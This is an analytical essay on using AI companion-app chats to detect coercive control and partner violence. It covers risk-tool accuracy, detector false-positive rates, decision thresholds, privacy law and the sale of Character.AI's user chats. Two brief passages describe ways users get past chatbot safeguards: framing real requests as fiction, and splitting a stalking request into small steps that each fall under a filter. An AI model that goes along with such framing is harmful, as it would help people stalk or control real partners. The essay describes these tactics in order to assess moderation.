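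Most British police forces use the DASH (domestic abuse, stalking and honour-based violence) checklist. An officer asks the victim the questions and then grades her risk of serious harm. *Dashing Hopes?* (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019) found that the checklist's results in police use were close to guessing.

The problem might have been the officers' grading, or the answers that a frightened woman gives to a stranger in uniform. *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment* (Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza, 2022) describes a statistical model that predicted abuse better than the officers' grades did, but the DASH answers added practically nothing to it. If that is right, teaching officers to grade the same answers more carefully would not help much. Research in Practice, a British organisation that summarises evidence for social care staff, notes that some forces have switched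 to another checklist, DARA, and lists complaints that DASH overstates risk in some cases and misses domestic homicides in others.

Richards (2009), who created the checklist, writes in *Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour Based Violence (DASH, 2009)* that risk assessment "is not a predictive process" and that there is no accurate way to predict which cases will end in homicide or further harm. An officer can still learn from a woman's answers that she needs a new lock or a place in a refuge.

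AUCs between 0.6 and 0.7 are normal for violence risk tools. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals and found AUCs for violent reoffending of 0.64 to 0.72, depending on the tool. These figures may be too high, since 49 of the 50 studies reviewed had a high risk of bias. Clinicians in these hospitals can know a patient for years and have his full record, which is much more information than a companion app has.

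### What a chat could reveal

The table lists six of the main risk factors for murder by a partner and what a companion chat could show about each. The percentages are the shares of women with each factor in the 11-city study by Campbell and colleagues, excluding unknown answers.

| Risk factor | Murdered women | Other abused women | Could a chat reveal it? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior strangulation | 56% | 10% | Usually not at all | A choking scene in a story is no evidence that he has choked a partner. Only an admission would be. |
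| Access to a gun | 65% | 24% | Usually not at all | He has little reason to mention a gun he owns, and a character may have one when he does not. |
| Recent separation | 55% | 35% | Yes | He may well tell a companion that his partner has left, and when. |
| Threats to kill | 74% | 15% | It could suggest them | He may threaten a character with her name, but the question is whether he has threatened her. |
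| Stalking | 21% | 6% | It could suggest it | Asking how to find her points towards stalking, but doesn't prove that he has followed her. |
| Control of daily life | 66% | 24% | It could suggest it | Rules for a character show what he imagines. A request about a real partner's phone is better evidence, but it is one act. |

Separation is the only one of the six factors that an ordinary chat is likely to establish, but by itself it is weak evidence that a woman will be killed, since a third of the abused women who were still alive had also separated. The two factors a chat would usually miss, strangulation and guns, were both far more common among the murdered women than among those still alive.

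The woman in conversation D could answer nearly every question on the form, because she lived with a controlling man and remembers what he did. If software took her for the abuser, it would give her a high score based on facts about her husband. The Danger Assessment would suit her well if a nurse gave it to her and she answered as herself.

### Why the accuracy does not transfer

A company could still write a program that looks for these six factors and adds up a score, but it could not claim even the original tool's modest AUC.

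One obstacle is that the tools rank danger among people already known to have been abused. All the women in the two American studies had reported violence by a partner to a researcher, a court, the police or a shelter, or had been killed by him. The score helps show which of them are in more danger. It was never meant to identify violent men, which is what a platform would need to do, and its user may not even have a partner. In the telephone survey for the 11-city study, only about one woman in ten qualified as abused. Nobody has tested the Danger Assessment on the other nine, and several of its questions, such as whether the violence has become more frequent, make no sense for them.

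Even among abused women, questions that predict severe violence in one group can fail to predict it in another. Sabri, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk for severe domestic violence and related homicides perpetrated by partners*, adapted the Danger Assessment for India and tested it on 150 women in rural Aligarh. Over the next three months, 58 of them suffered severe violence from a partner, meaning that he choked them or attacked them with a weapon. The partner's control of daily activities, ownership of a weapon and threats of suicide did not predict this violence, so the researchers dropped all three questions. They suggest that husbands' control was so widespread, and seemed so normal, that it did not distinguish the dangerous men from the others.

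Other forms of control, including isolating the woman from her family and friends and withholding necessities such as food, did predict severe violence. So did her in-laws' support for the abuse, which the American form omits. The revised form, with new questions and weights, had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the original. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose the questions and weights using the same 150 women on whom they tested the revised form.

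On a companion app, setting rules for a character might be a sign of danger if few users did it. If many users do it because the app makes dominant and submissive characters easy to create, it will distinguish dangerous men from harmless ones about as poorly as control did in Aligarh. Studies of wives can't show how common this behavior is among app users.

Relying on the man's account instead of the woman's is just as serious a problem. The woman answers the Danger Assessment because she knows what her partner has done, and only she can answer one of its questions, whether she believes he is capable of killing her. A man describing the same marriage has reasons to leave things out, and may not see them as abuse. The original SARA lists extreme minimisation or denial of past violence as a risk factor, which an assessor can spot only by comparing his account with someone else's.

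Allard and colleagues describe a study that shows how much SARA scores depend on the quality of the information. Two people scored the same cases. When the second worked from a recording of the interview, their total scores agreed closely, at 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When the second had only the first person's notes, agreement fell to 0.29, even though the first person knew what information SARA requires. A transcript of a man flirting with or shouting at a character is a worse source than those notes.

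A "yes" on the Danger Assessment is a claim that something happened. In conversation A, the man controls most of his girlfriend's daily activities, is constantly jealous, and may have threatened to kill her, but the girlfriend is fictional. Counting those as three yeses would raise his score for fictional events. A program could try to count only statements about real people, but in conversation B it would have to decide which parts of the scene are real.

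Information missing from a chat is also a problem. On a questionnaire, a "no" to the question about guns is evidence that there isn't one. When a chat doesn't mention a gun, it is most likely because the subject never came up. A program that counted missing answers as "no" would put nearly every user in the lowest risk band, including most of the dangerous ones. Leaving those answers blank would be more accurate, but too few would remain to calculate a score.

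A company could in principle build a new score and test it on its own users, with their partners' reports as the outcome. Until someone does that, the accuracy of a score from chats is unknown. The score would also produce false alarms, as any tool does when few of the people it screens are dangerous.

### What a man might tell only his chatbot

A good reply is that the usual informants also miss a great deal. Almost half of the murdered women in the American research had not recognised how much danger they were in. In about a third of cases, the person who knew the relationship best could not say whether the man had choked the woman or forced her to have sex. Police files can contain even less. *Heterosexual Intimate Partner Femicide*, a review of research on women killed by male partners, includes a Spanish study of 27 such killers, 81.5% of whom had no criminal history. A man who talks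 to an AI companion every night might mention that he has bought a gun, or that he put his hands round his wife's throat, even if she has never told anyone.

This is a sound reason to take some chats seriously, but it doesn't justify the score. The odds ratio of 9.9 for choking comes from interviews in which women and their relatives were asked about it. Nobody knows how often men volunteer to a chatbot that they have choked a partner, how often it is true or what they do next, so nobody can say how many points the admission should add. Some men exaggerate, as the Replika users who boasted on Reddit may have done, and the more careful abusers will say nothing.

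If a man writes, outside any story, that he choked his wife last night and that she is in the next room, a human reader can see the danger without a score. The research is more useful for knowing which details to take seriously. If the man in conversation B said outside the story that his former partner left him in the spring and that he has since bought a gun, those two details would be more alarming than months of writing punishments for the character.

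## How software could flag coercive control, and how often it would be wrong

On an app with millions of users, nobody will review a worrying conversation unless software picks it out first. The software would need to divide each chat into pieces, score each piece for signs of coercive control and work out which parts are fiction. If a score passed a set threshold, a human reviewer would look at the chat.

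### Messages, conversations and account histories

The simplest detector scores each message separately, so it lacks the context that can make a message alarming. In conversation A, where a man sets rules for a fictional girlfriend, he might type "Who were you with?" on Monday, "I said nine o'clock" on Wednesday and "You made me do this" on Friday. Any of these could appear in a love story or come from a tired husband. They are alarming only if the reader knows that he asks the question every night, that he invented the curfew and that "this" means three days of silence.

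McGlynn and colleagues find this weakness in the filters that chatbot companies use. Each message can fall below the level that triggers a filter even when the whole exchange is plainly harmful. Their example is a user who asks for help with stalking in small steps, none of which need be unlawful by itself. Such filters are especially poorly suited to detecting coercive control, because it consists of repeated behaviour.

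Scoring a whole conversation lets a program combine evidence from several messages, but it can easily overcount that evidence. Suppose messages enforcing a rule are twice as common in the chats of men who control a partner as in other men's chats (nobody has measured this). One such message would then double the odds that the user is one of those men, and five independent ones would multiply the odds by 32. But messages from the same story are not independent. Once a user decides to write about a jealous husband, the questions and curfews follow from the plot, so a program that doubled the odds for each message would give novelists very high scores.

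An account history covers months, so software reading it can connect a rule from March with a punishment in May. The history might also show that the user plays twenty characters, only one of them a bully. But two people may share an account, and the company would have to keep and search a lot of intimate text.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used software that judged each message together with up to five messages before it and up to five after. That is enough context to show an apology following a threat, but too little to connect a punishment on Friday with a rule set on Monday.

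### Replika's five categories

Replika says in a blog post that its software sorts every message, from the user or the chatbot, into one of five categories: safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. The company uses these tags during training to filter out harmful replies. During a chat, the model uses them, along with the user's relationship with the character, to choose a suitable answer. When the software detects self-harm, the app stops generating text and picks from a set of replies prepared by the company.

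Most of conversation A would probably get harmless tags. "Who were you with?" looks safe, and "I only ask because I love you" looks romantic. The girlfriend's apology would count as safe too, although it is the clearest sign that the punishment worked. An open threat should count as unsafe and name-calling as an insult, but a man who controls his girlfriend politely might never trigger either tag. None of the five categories covers rules, punishments or isolation, so counting tags over a month would find rude users more reliably than controlling ones.

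McGlynn and colleagues add that Replika doesn't explain what it treats as unsafe or insulting, or how high a message must score to count as either. The company also has scripts for steering risky conversations somewhere safer, but it mainly describes using them when users bring up self-harm or a topic that has suddenly become controversial.

Replika designed the tags to choose the next reply, and classifying single messages makes sense for that purpose. In 2023 it also announced a score called Relationship Bond, which would track a user's overall attitude towards the companion over time and reward kindness. Such a score would come closer to detecting abuse of a chatbot, but it would still measure manners. A courteous man with a long list of rules could score well, while the woman in conversation D would score badly because she types her former husband's insults in order to answer them.

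### What the labels record

To detect coercive control, a language model needs a definition of it and usually some examples that people have labelled. Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of emotional overreliance on a chatbot, such as a user telling it that nobody else can meet their needs, rather than signs of control. Their work is still the best guide to how detection might work, because they used real companion chats, the same kind of text a control detector would have to process.

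A group of 110 adults donated their chats from Character.AI and Replika, which included 12,726 messages from users. Three to five researchers read each conversation and marked every message for 14 behaviours, keeping a label if most of them agreed on it. Before they discussed their differences, their typical agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers then had three open-source language models look for the same behaviours. They judged the results mainly by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall, another name for sensitivity. The score runs from 0 to 1, and they required at least 0.70. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one version of the detector met that threshold. No version found the other two behaviours, which were the rarest, with five examples of one and one of the other.

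The scores would probably be lower on new chats. For each behaviour, the researchers tested many combinations of model and instructions and reported the best one, which they chose using the same conversations they scored it on. One behaviour's perfect score was based on seven examples from four conversations.

The rarity of the behaviours matters even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested every detector on sets with one true example for every four false ones, and they warn that precision would be different in ordinary use. For example, the detector for claims that the chatbot is uniquely able to meet the user's needs had an F1 of 0.957 in the test, but only 16 of the 12,726 messages contained such a claim. A detector could get about that score by finding 95% of the claims and wrongly flagging 1% of other messages, and 96% of its flags in the test would then be right. If the same detector ran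 on all 12,726 messages, it would find 15 of the 16 claims and wrongly flag about 127 other messages, so only about 11% of its flags would be right.

What a user types can also differ from what he does. Emotional reliance on a chatbot happens largely in the chat, so labelling the text comes close to recording the behaviour itself. Control of a wife happens at home, so the text is only indirect evidence of it.

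### Separating fiction from fact

Nguyen and colleagues read all 155 conversations in their collection and discarded 41 that consisted entirely of storytelling, because what people write in a story need not reflect how they feel. Software therefore never had to decide which conversations were fiction. Some fiction still remained. One of the 12 participants whose chats showed signs of harm was talking to an invented former partner about an invented breakup.

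A detector for rehearsal can't discard the stories, because rehearsal takes place in them. It would have to identify which parts of a story refer to real people. In conversation B, the character has the name and workplace of the man's former partner. Software could detect whether he had mentioned the same name outside the story, or whether he interrupted the story to say that he had driven past her office. The remark about driving past her office would be much better evidence, since writers often borrow names and jobs from people they know.

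If the software treated all fiction as harmless, users would soon learn to present real requests as fiction. McGlynn and colleagues report that people already do this to get answers a chatbot would otherwise refuse to give, and that online communities share ways of doing it. But software that treated fiction as fact would wrongly flag novelists for what their characters do. Some errors of both kinds are unavoidable, so the company would have to decide which kind is worse.

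### How well software finds partner abuse in text

Most research on detecting partner abuse uses text by or about victims. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of Computational Text Analysis Methods* (Neubauer, Straw and colleagues, 2023) found 22 studies, 15 of which used social media. In one of the other seven, software analysed pregnant women's diaries and identified those experiencing partner violence with an AUC of 0.75.

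Zhang, Fang and Krishnakumar (2026), in *Detecting Patterns of Intimate Partner Violence Using Qualitative Analyses and Machine Learning*, looked for coercive control specifically. They collected 400 posts by women on three forums for survivors of abuse and labelled the kinds of abuse each woman described. They trained three types of software on 80% of the text and tested them on the rest. The best one found 76% of the passages about coercive control, and 77% of its flags were right.

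That precision would not hold in a companion app. Coercive control appeared in 259 of the 400 posts (65%), far more than in any ordinary group of users. Harmless posts were so scarce that the researchers added paragraphs from books about young people's romances, which software may be able to tell apart from forum posts without recognizing abuse. In a separate analysis, the words typical of posts about coercive control included "threat" and "afraid", but also "sorry", "worry", "message" and "visit", which appear in most couples' messages.

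Forum posts also describe control from the victim's side. A woman might write that her husband won't let her see her sister, while he might write only that he would rather she stayed in tonight. Software trained on posts like hers could become good at finding victims but still be poor at finding the men who control them.

Large language models are good at recognising partner violence in short written accounts. Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, surveyed 50 people who had experienced partner violence and turned their answers into short case histories. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet both recognised partner violence in all 50. GPT-4's severity rating matched the person's own in 88% of cases, and Claude's in 86%. But every case history involved some risk, so the test could not show how often the models would raise a false alarm. The researchers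 had also written each history as a clear summary focused on one problem. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, which used real chats, a therapy chatbot called Amanda identified risk in only a minority of the cases where a human reader did.

Both models in that test are more than two years old, and current ones would probably do better. Models may get much better at noticing hints and following a story over several months, but they still couldn't tell whether a man has a wife if he never mentions one.

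When a text makes clear who did what, even older software can distinguish abusers from victims. Botelle, Bhavsar and colleagues (2022), in *Can natural language processing models extract and classify instances of interpersonal violence*, used software to determine whether records from a large London mental health service described violence, and whether the patient was the victim, the perpetrator or a witness. Neubauer and colleagues report that its F1 scores were above 0.89. But the clinicians who wrote the records had already asked the patients what happened, whereas a companion app would have only the chat.

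Conversations in which one person manipulates another are harder to collect. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) compares a collection of 4,000 dialogues from film scripts, one of 1,038 from courtrooms, and the newest, which has 5,000 from web videos. A detector trained only on film scripts would learn what manipulation sounds like but couldn't learn to tell fiction from fact, because all its examples are fiction. *SecondLook* (2025) is a collection of text messages for detecting abuse between dating partners, but it is meant for flagging messages as abusive or not, which again raises the problem of judging each one alone.

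British universities are developing tools that would help the police search for coercive control in messages between real partners. Edge Hill University's *AI tool designed to identify coercive language patterns receives Home Office funding* describes one that would save officers from searching a victim's phone by hand. The University of Huddersfield's *Hybrid AI tool unmasks hidden digital abuse to transform forensic investigations* describes another, for text messages and other digital evidence. Their task is easier than a companion company's because the messages went to a real person, whose replies are often on the same phone, and because the police already have a reason to suspect abuse.

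Only one of the detection studies described here tested its predictions against records of what abusers did later. In that study, summarised by Neubauer and colleagues, George Karystianis and colleagues used police descriptions of domestic violence incidents in New South Wales, linked to mental health records, to predict later offences. Their best accuracy was 69%, for predicting breaches of court orders that protect victims. In the other studies, the labels were based on what a victim, a clinician or a reader of the text believed. The Australian study covered only people whom the police had already visited, and it could count a later offence only if someone reported it.

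### Ten million users

A detector can be accurate for each user and still be wrong in most of its flags. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged users who are true cases, depends on the base rate as well as on the detector:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The first product is the share of all users the detector flags correctly, and the second is the share it flags wrongly. If true cases are rare, the second can be much larger, because even a small error rate applies to nearly all users.

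Suppose an app has 10 million users and a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Suppose also that 2% of users are controlling a real partner and 0.1% will commit severe violence against one. All of these figures are assumptions.

| | Controlling a real partner | Will commit severe violence |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed base rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| True cases | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct flags | 160,000 | 8,000 |
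| Missed cases | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong flags | 490,000 | 499,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 1.6% |
| Specificity needed for half to be right | 98.4% | 99.92% |

For severe violence, the detector would wrongly flag about 62 people for every one it flagged correctly. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about eight of every 10,000 harmless users, compared with 500 in the example.

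Surveys suggest that 2% is a reasonable guess for the base rate of coercive control. In the 2020 Crime Survey for England and Wales, cited by Neubauer and colleagues, 4.9% of women and 2.1% of men had experienced non-sexual abuse by a partner in the past year, or about 3.5% of adults. If each victim had one abuser, about 3.5% of adults would also be abusers, though not all of that abuse is coercive control. At a base rate of 3.5%, 37% of the flags would be right. But companion users may differ from other adults, and many have no partner to control.

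The 0.1% figure for severe violence is much less certain and only illustrates what happens when the outcome is rare. Police in England and Wales recorded roughly one coercive control offence for every thousand adults in the year to March 2022, so a company trying to predict which users would end up in those records would face a similar base rate.

The assumed accuracy is generous. A sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% imply an AUC of about 0.96, if the scores of true cases and of other users follow bell curves of the same width. Tools that question victims directly usually have AUCs of 0.6 to 0.7 when researchers compare their predictions with what happens later. With an AUC of 0.7 and the same specificity, the detector would find only about 18% of the men who control a partner, and 7% of its flags would be right.

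Human reviewers would remove some of the errors. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 650,000 flags for control would take about 108,000 hours, or about 64 full-time staff working for a year, which a large company could afford. If the reviewers were as accurate as the software and their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes, they would confirm 128,000 of the correct flags and 24,500 of the wrong ones, so 84% of the confirmed cases would be right.

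Human reviewers' mistakes would be related to the software's, because both would read the same chats. If neither could tell from the text whether a girlfriend was real, a second reading would not help. McGlynn and colleagues also warn that human reviewers tend to defer to automated decisions. Review would work best where the software had misunderstood the text, for example by mistaking a film quotation for a threat.

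### Who would be wrongly flagged, and who would be missed

A specificity of 95% is an average, and the error rate would vary between users. Most users never write about rules and punishments, so the detector would hardly ever flag them. Most of the wrong flags would be for people who have good reasons to write about control.

Survivors would be among the worst affected. The woman in conversation D repeats her former husband's words, and other survivors may paste in his messages to ask whether they are normal. If the 10 million companion users resemble the adults in the Crime Survey and half are women, about 350,000 of them have experienced partner abuse in the past year. That is more than the 200,000 abusers in the worked example, and it excludes everyone whose abuse ended earlier. Victims also have more reason than abusers to describe what happened. A company that flagged survivors as abusers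 could frighten them away from the app or repeat an accusation they have already heard at home.

The software would often flag writers as well, because a good novel about coercive control should contain the same slow build-up that a good detector is designed to find. McGlynn and colleagues point out that automated moderation struggles to tell a user revising a manuscript on a painful subject from one who wants to degrade a character for sexual pleasure.

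Some consenting adults enjoy relationships in which one partner sets rules and the other accepts punishments. Their roleplay could match the College of Policing's rule of thumb for abuse, but it differs from abuse because both people agreed to it and either can stop. They may have agreed in person long before the chat began, so their agreement may not appear in it. A character's consent can't settle the matter either, since the user may have written it into the character's description.

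Trainee counsellors, police officers and refuge workers might use a chatbot to practise talking to an abuser or a victim. An instructor who plays the abuser well would trigger some of the false alarms that are hardest to tell from real cases. The company could exempt the accounts on a training course it knew about, but it couldn't distinguish a student practising at home from any other user.

The detector would also miss many dangerous men. Some control their partners without mentioning it to a chatbot, and many don't use companion apps. In conversation C, a man asks for one mild message to persuade his wife to share her location, and a detector tuned to long patterns could easily miss it. A man who knows the company is looking for signs of control can use another app or leave out his reasons. Over time, a growing share of the users who trigger the detector would be people who have nothing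 to hide or don't know the detector exists.

Gaps in the training data also cause misses. Zhang and colleagues kept only posts in which a woman referred to her partner as a man. A detector trained on these posts would have no examples of women who control their partners, or of control between two men. It might find a much smaller share of abusers in those groups than overall, and a single sensitivity figure would not show this.

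### When a flag justifies acting

Whether a 25% chance of being right is good enough depends on what the company plans to do. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is a true case. Acting on a true case brings a benefit B, and acting on a false one does harm H, both compared with doing nothing. On average, acting is worthwhile if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

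Rearranging this, the company should act when

p > H ÷ (H + B)

as long as both B and H are positive. If the benefit and the harm are equal, p must be above one half. If the benefit is nine times the harm, 10% is enough. In the worked example, the benefit of acting on a correct flag would have to be just over three times the harm of a wrong one for control, and more than 62 times for severe violence.

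Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that a company needs stronger evidence for more intrusive responses, and that automated detection alone should not justify a drastic one. A prompt that asks the user to reflect does little harm if the software is wrong, so H is small and a low probability may be enough. Telling a third party can greatly harm an innocent user, so the probability must be higher. One detector could therefore need a different cut-off for each response.

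The right probability to use is the one for the particular user, which can be far below the average for everyone flagged. With the same bell curves as before and a base rate of 2%, 25% of all flags would be right, but a user who only just reached the cut-off would have about a 5% chance of being someone who controls a partner. To justify acting against that user, the benefit would have to be 18 times the harm. A company that looked only at the average would act against many users it should leave alone under the rule.

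It is also easy to overestimate B by assuming that acting always prevents the assault. Suppose that preventing a severe assault is worth 1,000 times as much as the harm of acting against an innocent user. If acting always worked, the threshold would be just under 0.1%, and at the assumed base rate the company could act against every user without reading any chats. If acting prevents the assault only once in fifty times, B is 20 times H and the threshold rises to 4.8%. The average flag for severe violence, at 1.6%, would no longer be enough. Nobody knows how often acting on a companion chat would prevent an assault.

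B and H also affect different people. The benefit goes mainly to a partner who may never hear of the detector, and the harm to a user who has done nothing wrong. To compare them with the formula, someone must first decide how much benefit to one justifies a given harm to the other, and people will disagree about that.

B can be negative. A man who learns that the company has flagged him may conclude that his wife complained, and punish her for it. If acting leaves her worse off on average, it does harm whether the flag is right or wrong, so no probability that the flag is right can justify it. (The first form of the rule still works here, but the second does not, because dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality.) A more accurate detector would then do more harm, because the company would respond in more of the cases where its response endangers a woman.

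## What monitoring would cost in privacy

Coercive control is a pattern over months, so a company that wants to detect it has to keep and search months of chats. Those chats can be very intimate. In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analysed 111 posts and about 4,400 comments from a Reddit forum for Replika users. Users told the app about their mental health, sexual preferences and personal lives, much as they might tell a partner or close friend. People who post on such a forum may be more attached to the app than most users, but they probably also have some of the longest histories to search.

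### What scoring an account requires

Typical use of Character.AI is two hours a day, according to a Justice Department filing reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). At that rate, a detector that looked back three months would process about 180 hours of one person's conversations.

The company would also have to infer things that many users would never volunteer, such as whether a girlfriend is real, whether a punishment scene reflects a sexual taste and whether the user is committing a crime. Making the detector more accurate could make it more intrusive, because the company would have to work out which users enjoy consensual dominance and submission, and which are survivors of abuse, in order to leave them alone.

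In the earlier example of an app with ten million users, staff would then read the flagged chats of 650,000 people, about three-quarters of whom were wrongly flagged.

A chatbot already processes the conversation to reply, so it can object to a threat or decline to write a message without creating a record about the user.

| | Reacting within a conversation | Scoring accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Text used | The current conversation | Months of history |
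| New record about the user | None | A score and the passages behind it |
| New readers | None | Staff who review flags |
| A rule set in March and a punishment in May | Misses the connection | Can connect them |
| If someone hacks, sues or buys the company | No score to obtain | Scores and passages may change hands |

Companion apps store chats to let a character remember the user, so a chat isn't private even if the system reacts only within the conversation. Account scoring, unlike reacting within the conversation, also creates a searchable list of suspected abusers.

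### What companies do now

One tech worker told McGlynn and colleagues in December 2025, "My company treats chatbot inputs as private content." The company scans for child sexual abuse material, but no software flags other violations for his team. The researchers don't name the company, so it is unclear how many users this policy covers.

An exception for child abuse images is easier to keep narrow than one for coercive control would be. A company can compare a picture with digital fingerprints of known illegal images, which are illegal regardless of context. A list of forbidden sentences could not identify coercive control this way, because a question like "Who were you with?" can be part of it but is usually harmless.

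Other companies do more. McGlynn and colleagues report that OpenAI runs automated checks on ChatGPT's output and estimates which accounts may belong to under-18s so it can give them extra protections. So drawing conclusions about users from their accounts is not new. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), Character.AI gave risk scores to users it had flagged. Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company also promised stronger oversight of conversations this year. xAI bans the use of its chatbot Grok for stalking but has not publicly explained how Grok should recognise such requests.

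McGlynn and colleagues object that treating chats as private leaves them without oversight or moderation, so abuse can continue unseen. They are right that a company can't find abuse it doesn't look for. But it could fix much of what they describe without identifying anyone. It can send its model invented requests for help with stalking, then retrain the model to refuse them. They also want companies to treat this abuse as a problem with the model and not only as misuse by users. They recommend systems that track escalation across a conversation, which is less intrusive than tracking a person across months. Their objection is harder to answer when a user discloses violence against a real person, because retraining the model doesn't help that person.

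### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version give special protection to data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR's protection covers data that could be used to infer a person's sexual orientation, such as a spouse's name. A company that searched romantic roleplay for signs of control would struggle to deny that it was handling sensitive data.

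A company needs a specific legal ground to process such data, for example the user's explicit consent. Consent works badly here because users must give it freely and can withdraw it, so the men with the most to hide could opt out. A user also cannot consent on behalf of his former partner, whose name and workplace appear in conversation B.

A score that marks a man as probably controlling his partner would also count in the UK as data about a criminal offence, because the Data Protection Act 2018 covers alleged offences as well as convictions. The Act allows organisations to use such data without consent when this is necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts and asking for consent would defeat that purpose. A company would find it hard to show that it is necessary to search everybody's chats with a detector that is usually wrong, when nobody knows whether acting on its flags helps. It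 would have a much better case for keeping one conversation in which a man writes, outside any story, that he choked his wife.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Reporting someone to the police would very likely qualify. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. A company therefore probably couldn't satisfy the rule by employing a reviewer who approved every flag. The UK relaxed its version in 2025 but kept tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data.

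In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but leaves companies free to search their own servers. If the government requires or encourages a search, however, a court may treat the company as an agent of the government, and the search may then need a warrant. Congress avoided this problem for child abuse images by requiring companies to report any they find but not to search for them. If Congress ordered companies to search for coercive control, a court might exclude the resulting evidence from the trial of a dangerous man.

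American law can also give companies a reason to have staff read more chats. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that an investigator needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images, because no Google employee had viewed them. Other appeals courts have disagreed. Where the *Wilson* rule applies, police may be able to act faster on a reported chat if an employee read it before the company reported it.

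Federal law gives Americans little protection against the company itself. Congress has never passed a general privacy law. The federal rules on medical records bind doctors, hospitals and insurers, so they don't normally cover a chatbot character that calls itself a therapist. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a user's protection depends heavily on what the company promised. Some states, including California, give users more protection.

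### Surveillance objections

A system built to find abusers could later serve other purposes. In 2021 Apple announced software that would check photos on a user's iPhone for known child abuse images before they were uploaded to iCloud. Critics warned that governments could demand the same check for other pictures, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. A chat detector could be even easier to redirect, since that might only require rewriting a language model's instructions. A government that punishes homosexuality could order a company to search the same chat histories for gay users.

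The archive exists whether or not anyone searches it for abuse, so monitoring creates only part of this risk. Monitoring adds search tools, staff with permission to open the archive, and a precedent for handing over what they find.

Monitoring would also affect some groups more than others. McGlynn and colleagues point out that the people who label training data have prejudices about gender, race and what counts as normal speech, and that a model learns from their labels. A detector could therefore mistake one community's blunt speech for threats. Even if error rates were the same for every group, a wrong report to the police could do far more damage to a migrant with an insecure visa than to a citizen with a good lawyer.

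Users with technical skills could avoid monitoring. McGlynn and colleagues describe "character cards", small files that define a character and work with any compatible model, including one on the user's own computer. A man could move his obedient girlfriend character to an unmonitored service in a few minutes.

People who keep using a monitored chatbot may censor themselves. A novelist might drop a violent husband from a draft, and a couple might stop writing about a fantasy they both enjoy. It would be worse if people stopped asking for help. A man frightened by his own jealousy might ask a chatbot how to stop checking his wife's phone. He may be easier to influence than most controlling men, but he would have good reason to keep quiet if his question could end up in a file. Therapists promise confidentiality partly so that people will talk about problems like his.

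Monitoring might also discourage survivors from mentioning abuse, and even a small effect could matter. In the example of ten million users, about 350,000 women had experienced partner abuse in the past year. If monitoring led one in twenty of them to stop mentioning it, about 17,500 women would lose a place to talk about it. If the company helped a partner once in every fifty correct flags, it would help 3,200 partners. Both rates are guesses, and preventing an assault is worth more than preserving a conversation. But although the company could count its flags, it would not know how many women had stopped mentioning abuse.

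### When an abuser can read the chats

When the user is the victim, her safety can depend on her own privacy. Monitoring is therefore not always a trade between a possible abuser's privacy and his partner's safety, though people often describe it that way.

A controlling man may know his partner's passcode or insist on seeing her phone every evening. He can then open the app and read what she has written about him, including any plan to leave. That danger exists without monitoring, but an alert can make it worse. The woman in conversation D, who replays her former husband's abuse, might delete each chat when she finishes. If she still lived with him, an email about domestic abuse or a notification on her lock screen would reveal what she had tried to hide.

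Deleting the chat might not remove the passages the company had saved for its reviewers. The GDPR gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. This right normally protects users, but a man who controls his partner's email account could request a copy in her name and receive the passages and the score.

If a man who threatens his partner shares an account with her, the company may record his threats under her name. Asking who is typing, or whether it is safe to get in touch, wouldn't solve this because he may be the one who answers. A cautious company would therefore send nothing outside the app and show no warning label in the account settings. Even a helpful reply inside the conversation stays on the screen until someone deletes it, and he could read it there.

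### The sale of Character.AI

A company that users trust with their chats may later try to sell those chats. Character.AI's users talk to characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. On 23 November, 42 attorneys general challenged its plan to auction the platform along with the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

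The Illinois Attorney General, one of the 42, says that the sale would link each chat to the user's profile and IP address, and include the risk scores of flagged users. The sale could also have included a score for coercive control, whatever the existing scores measured. In its privacy policy, Character.AI had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Smalley reports that the Justice Department called the policy "ambiguous" because it also suggested that the company could sell at least some chats.

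The leading bidder in Character.AI's sale, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed on 13 November and signed a $10 million contract three days later. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, found that Character.AI's promises about users' consent would lapse when the sale closed, and that the buyer accepted no privacy rules afterwards. The attorneys general add that the buyer could resell the data and ignore requests to delete it. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge let the bid proceed on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors.

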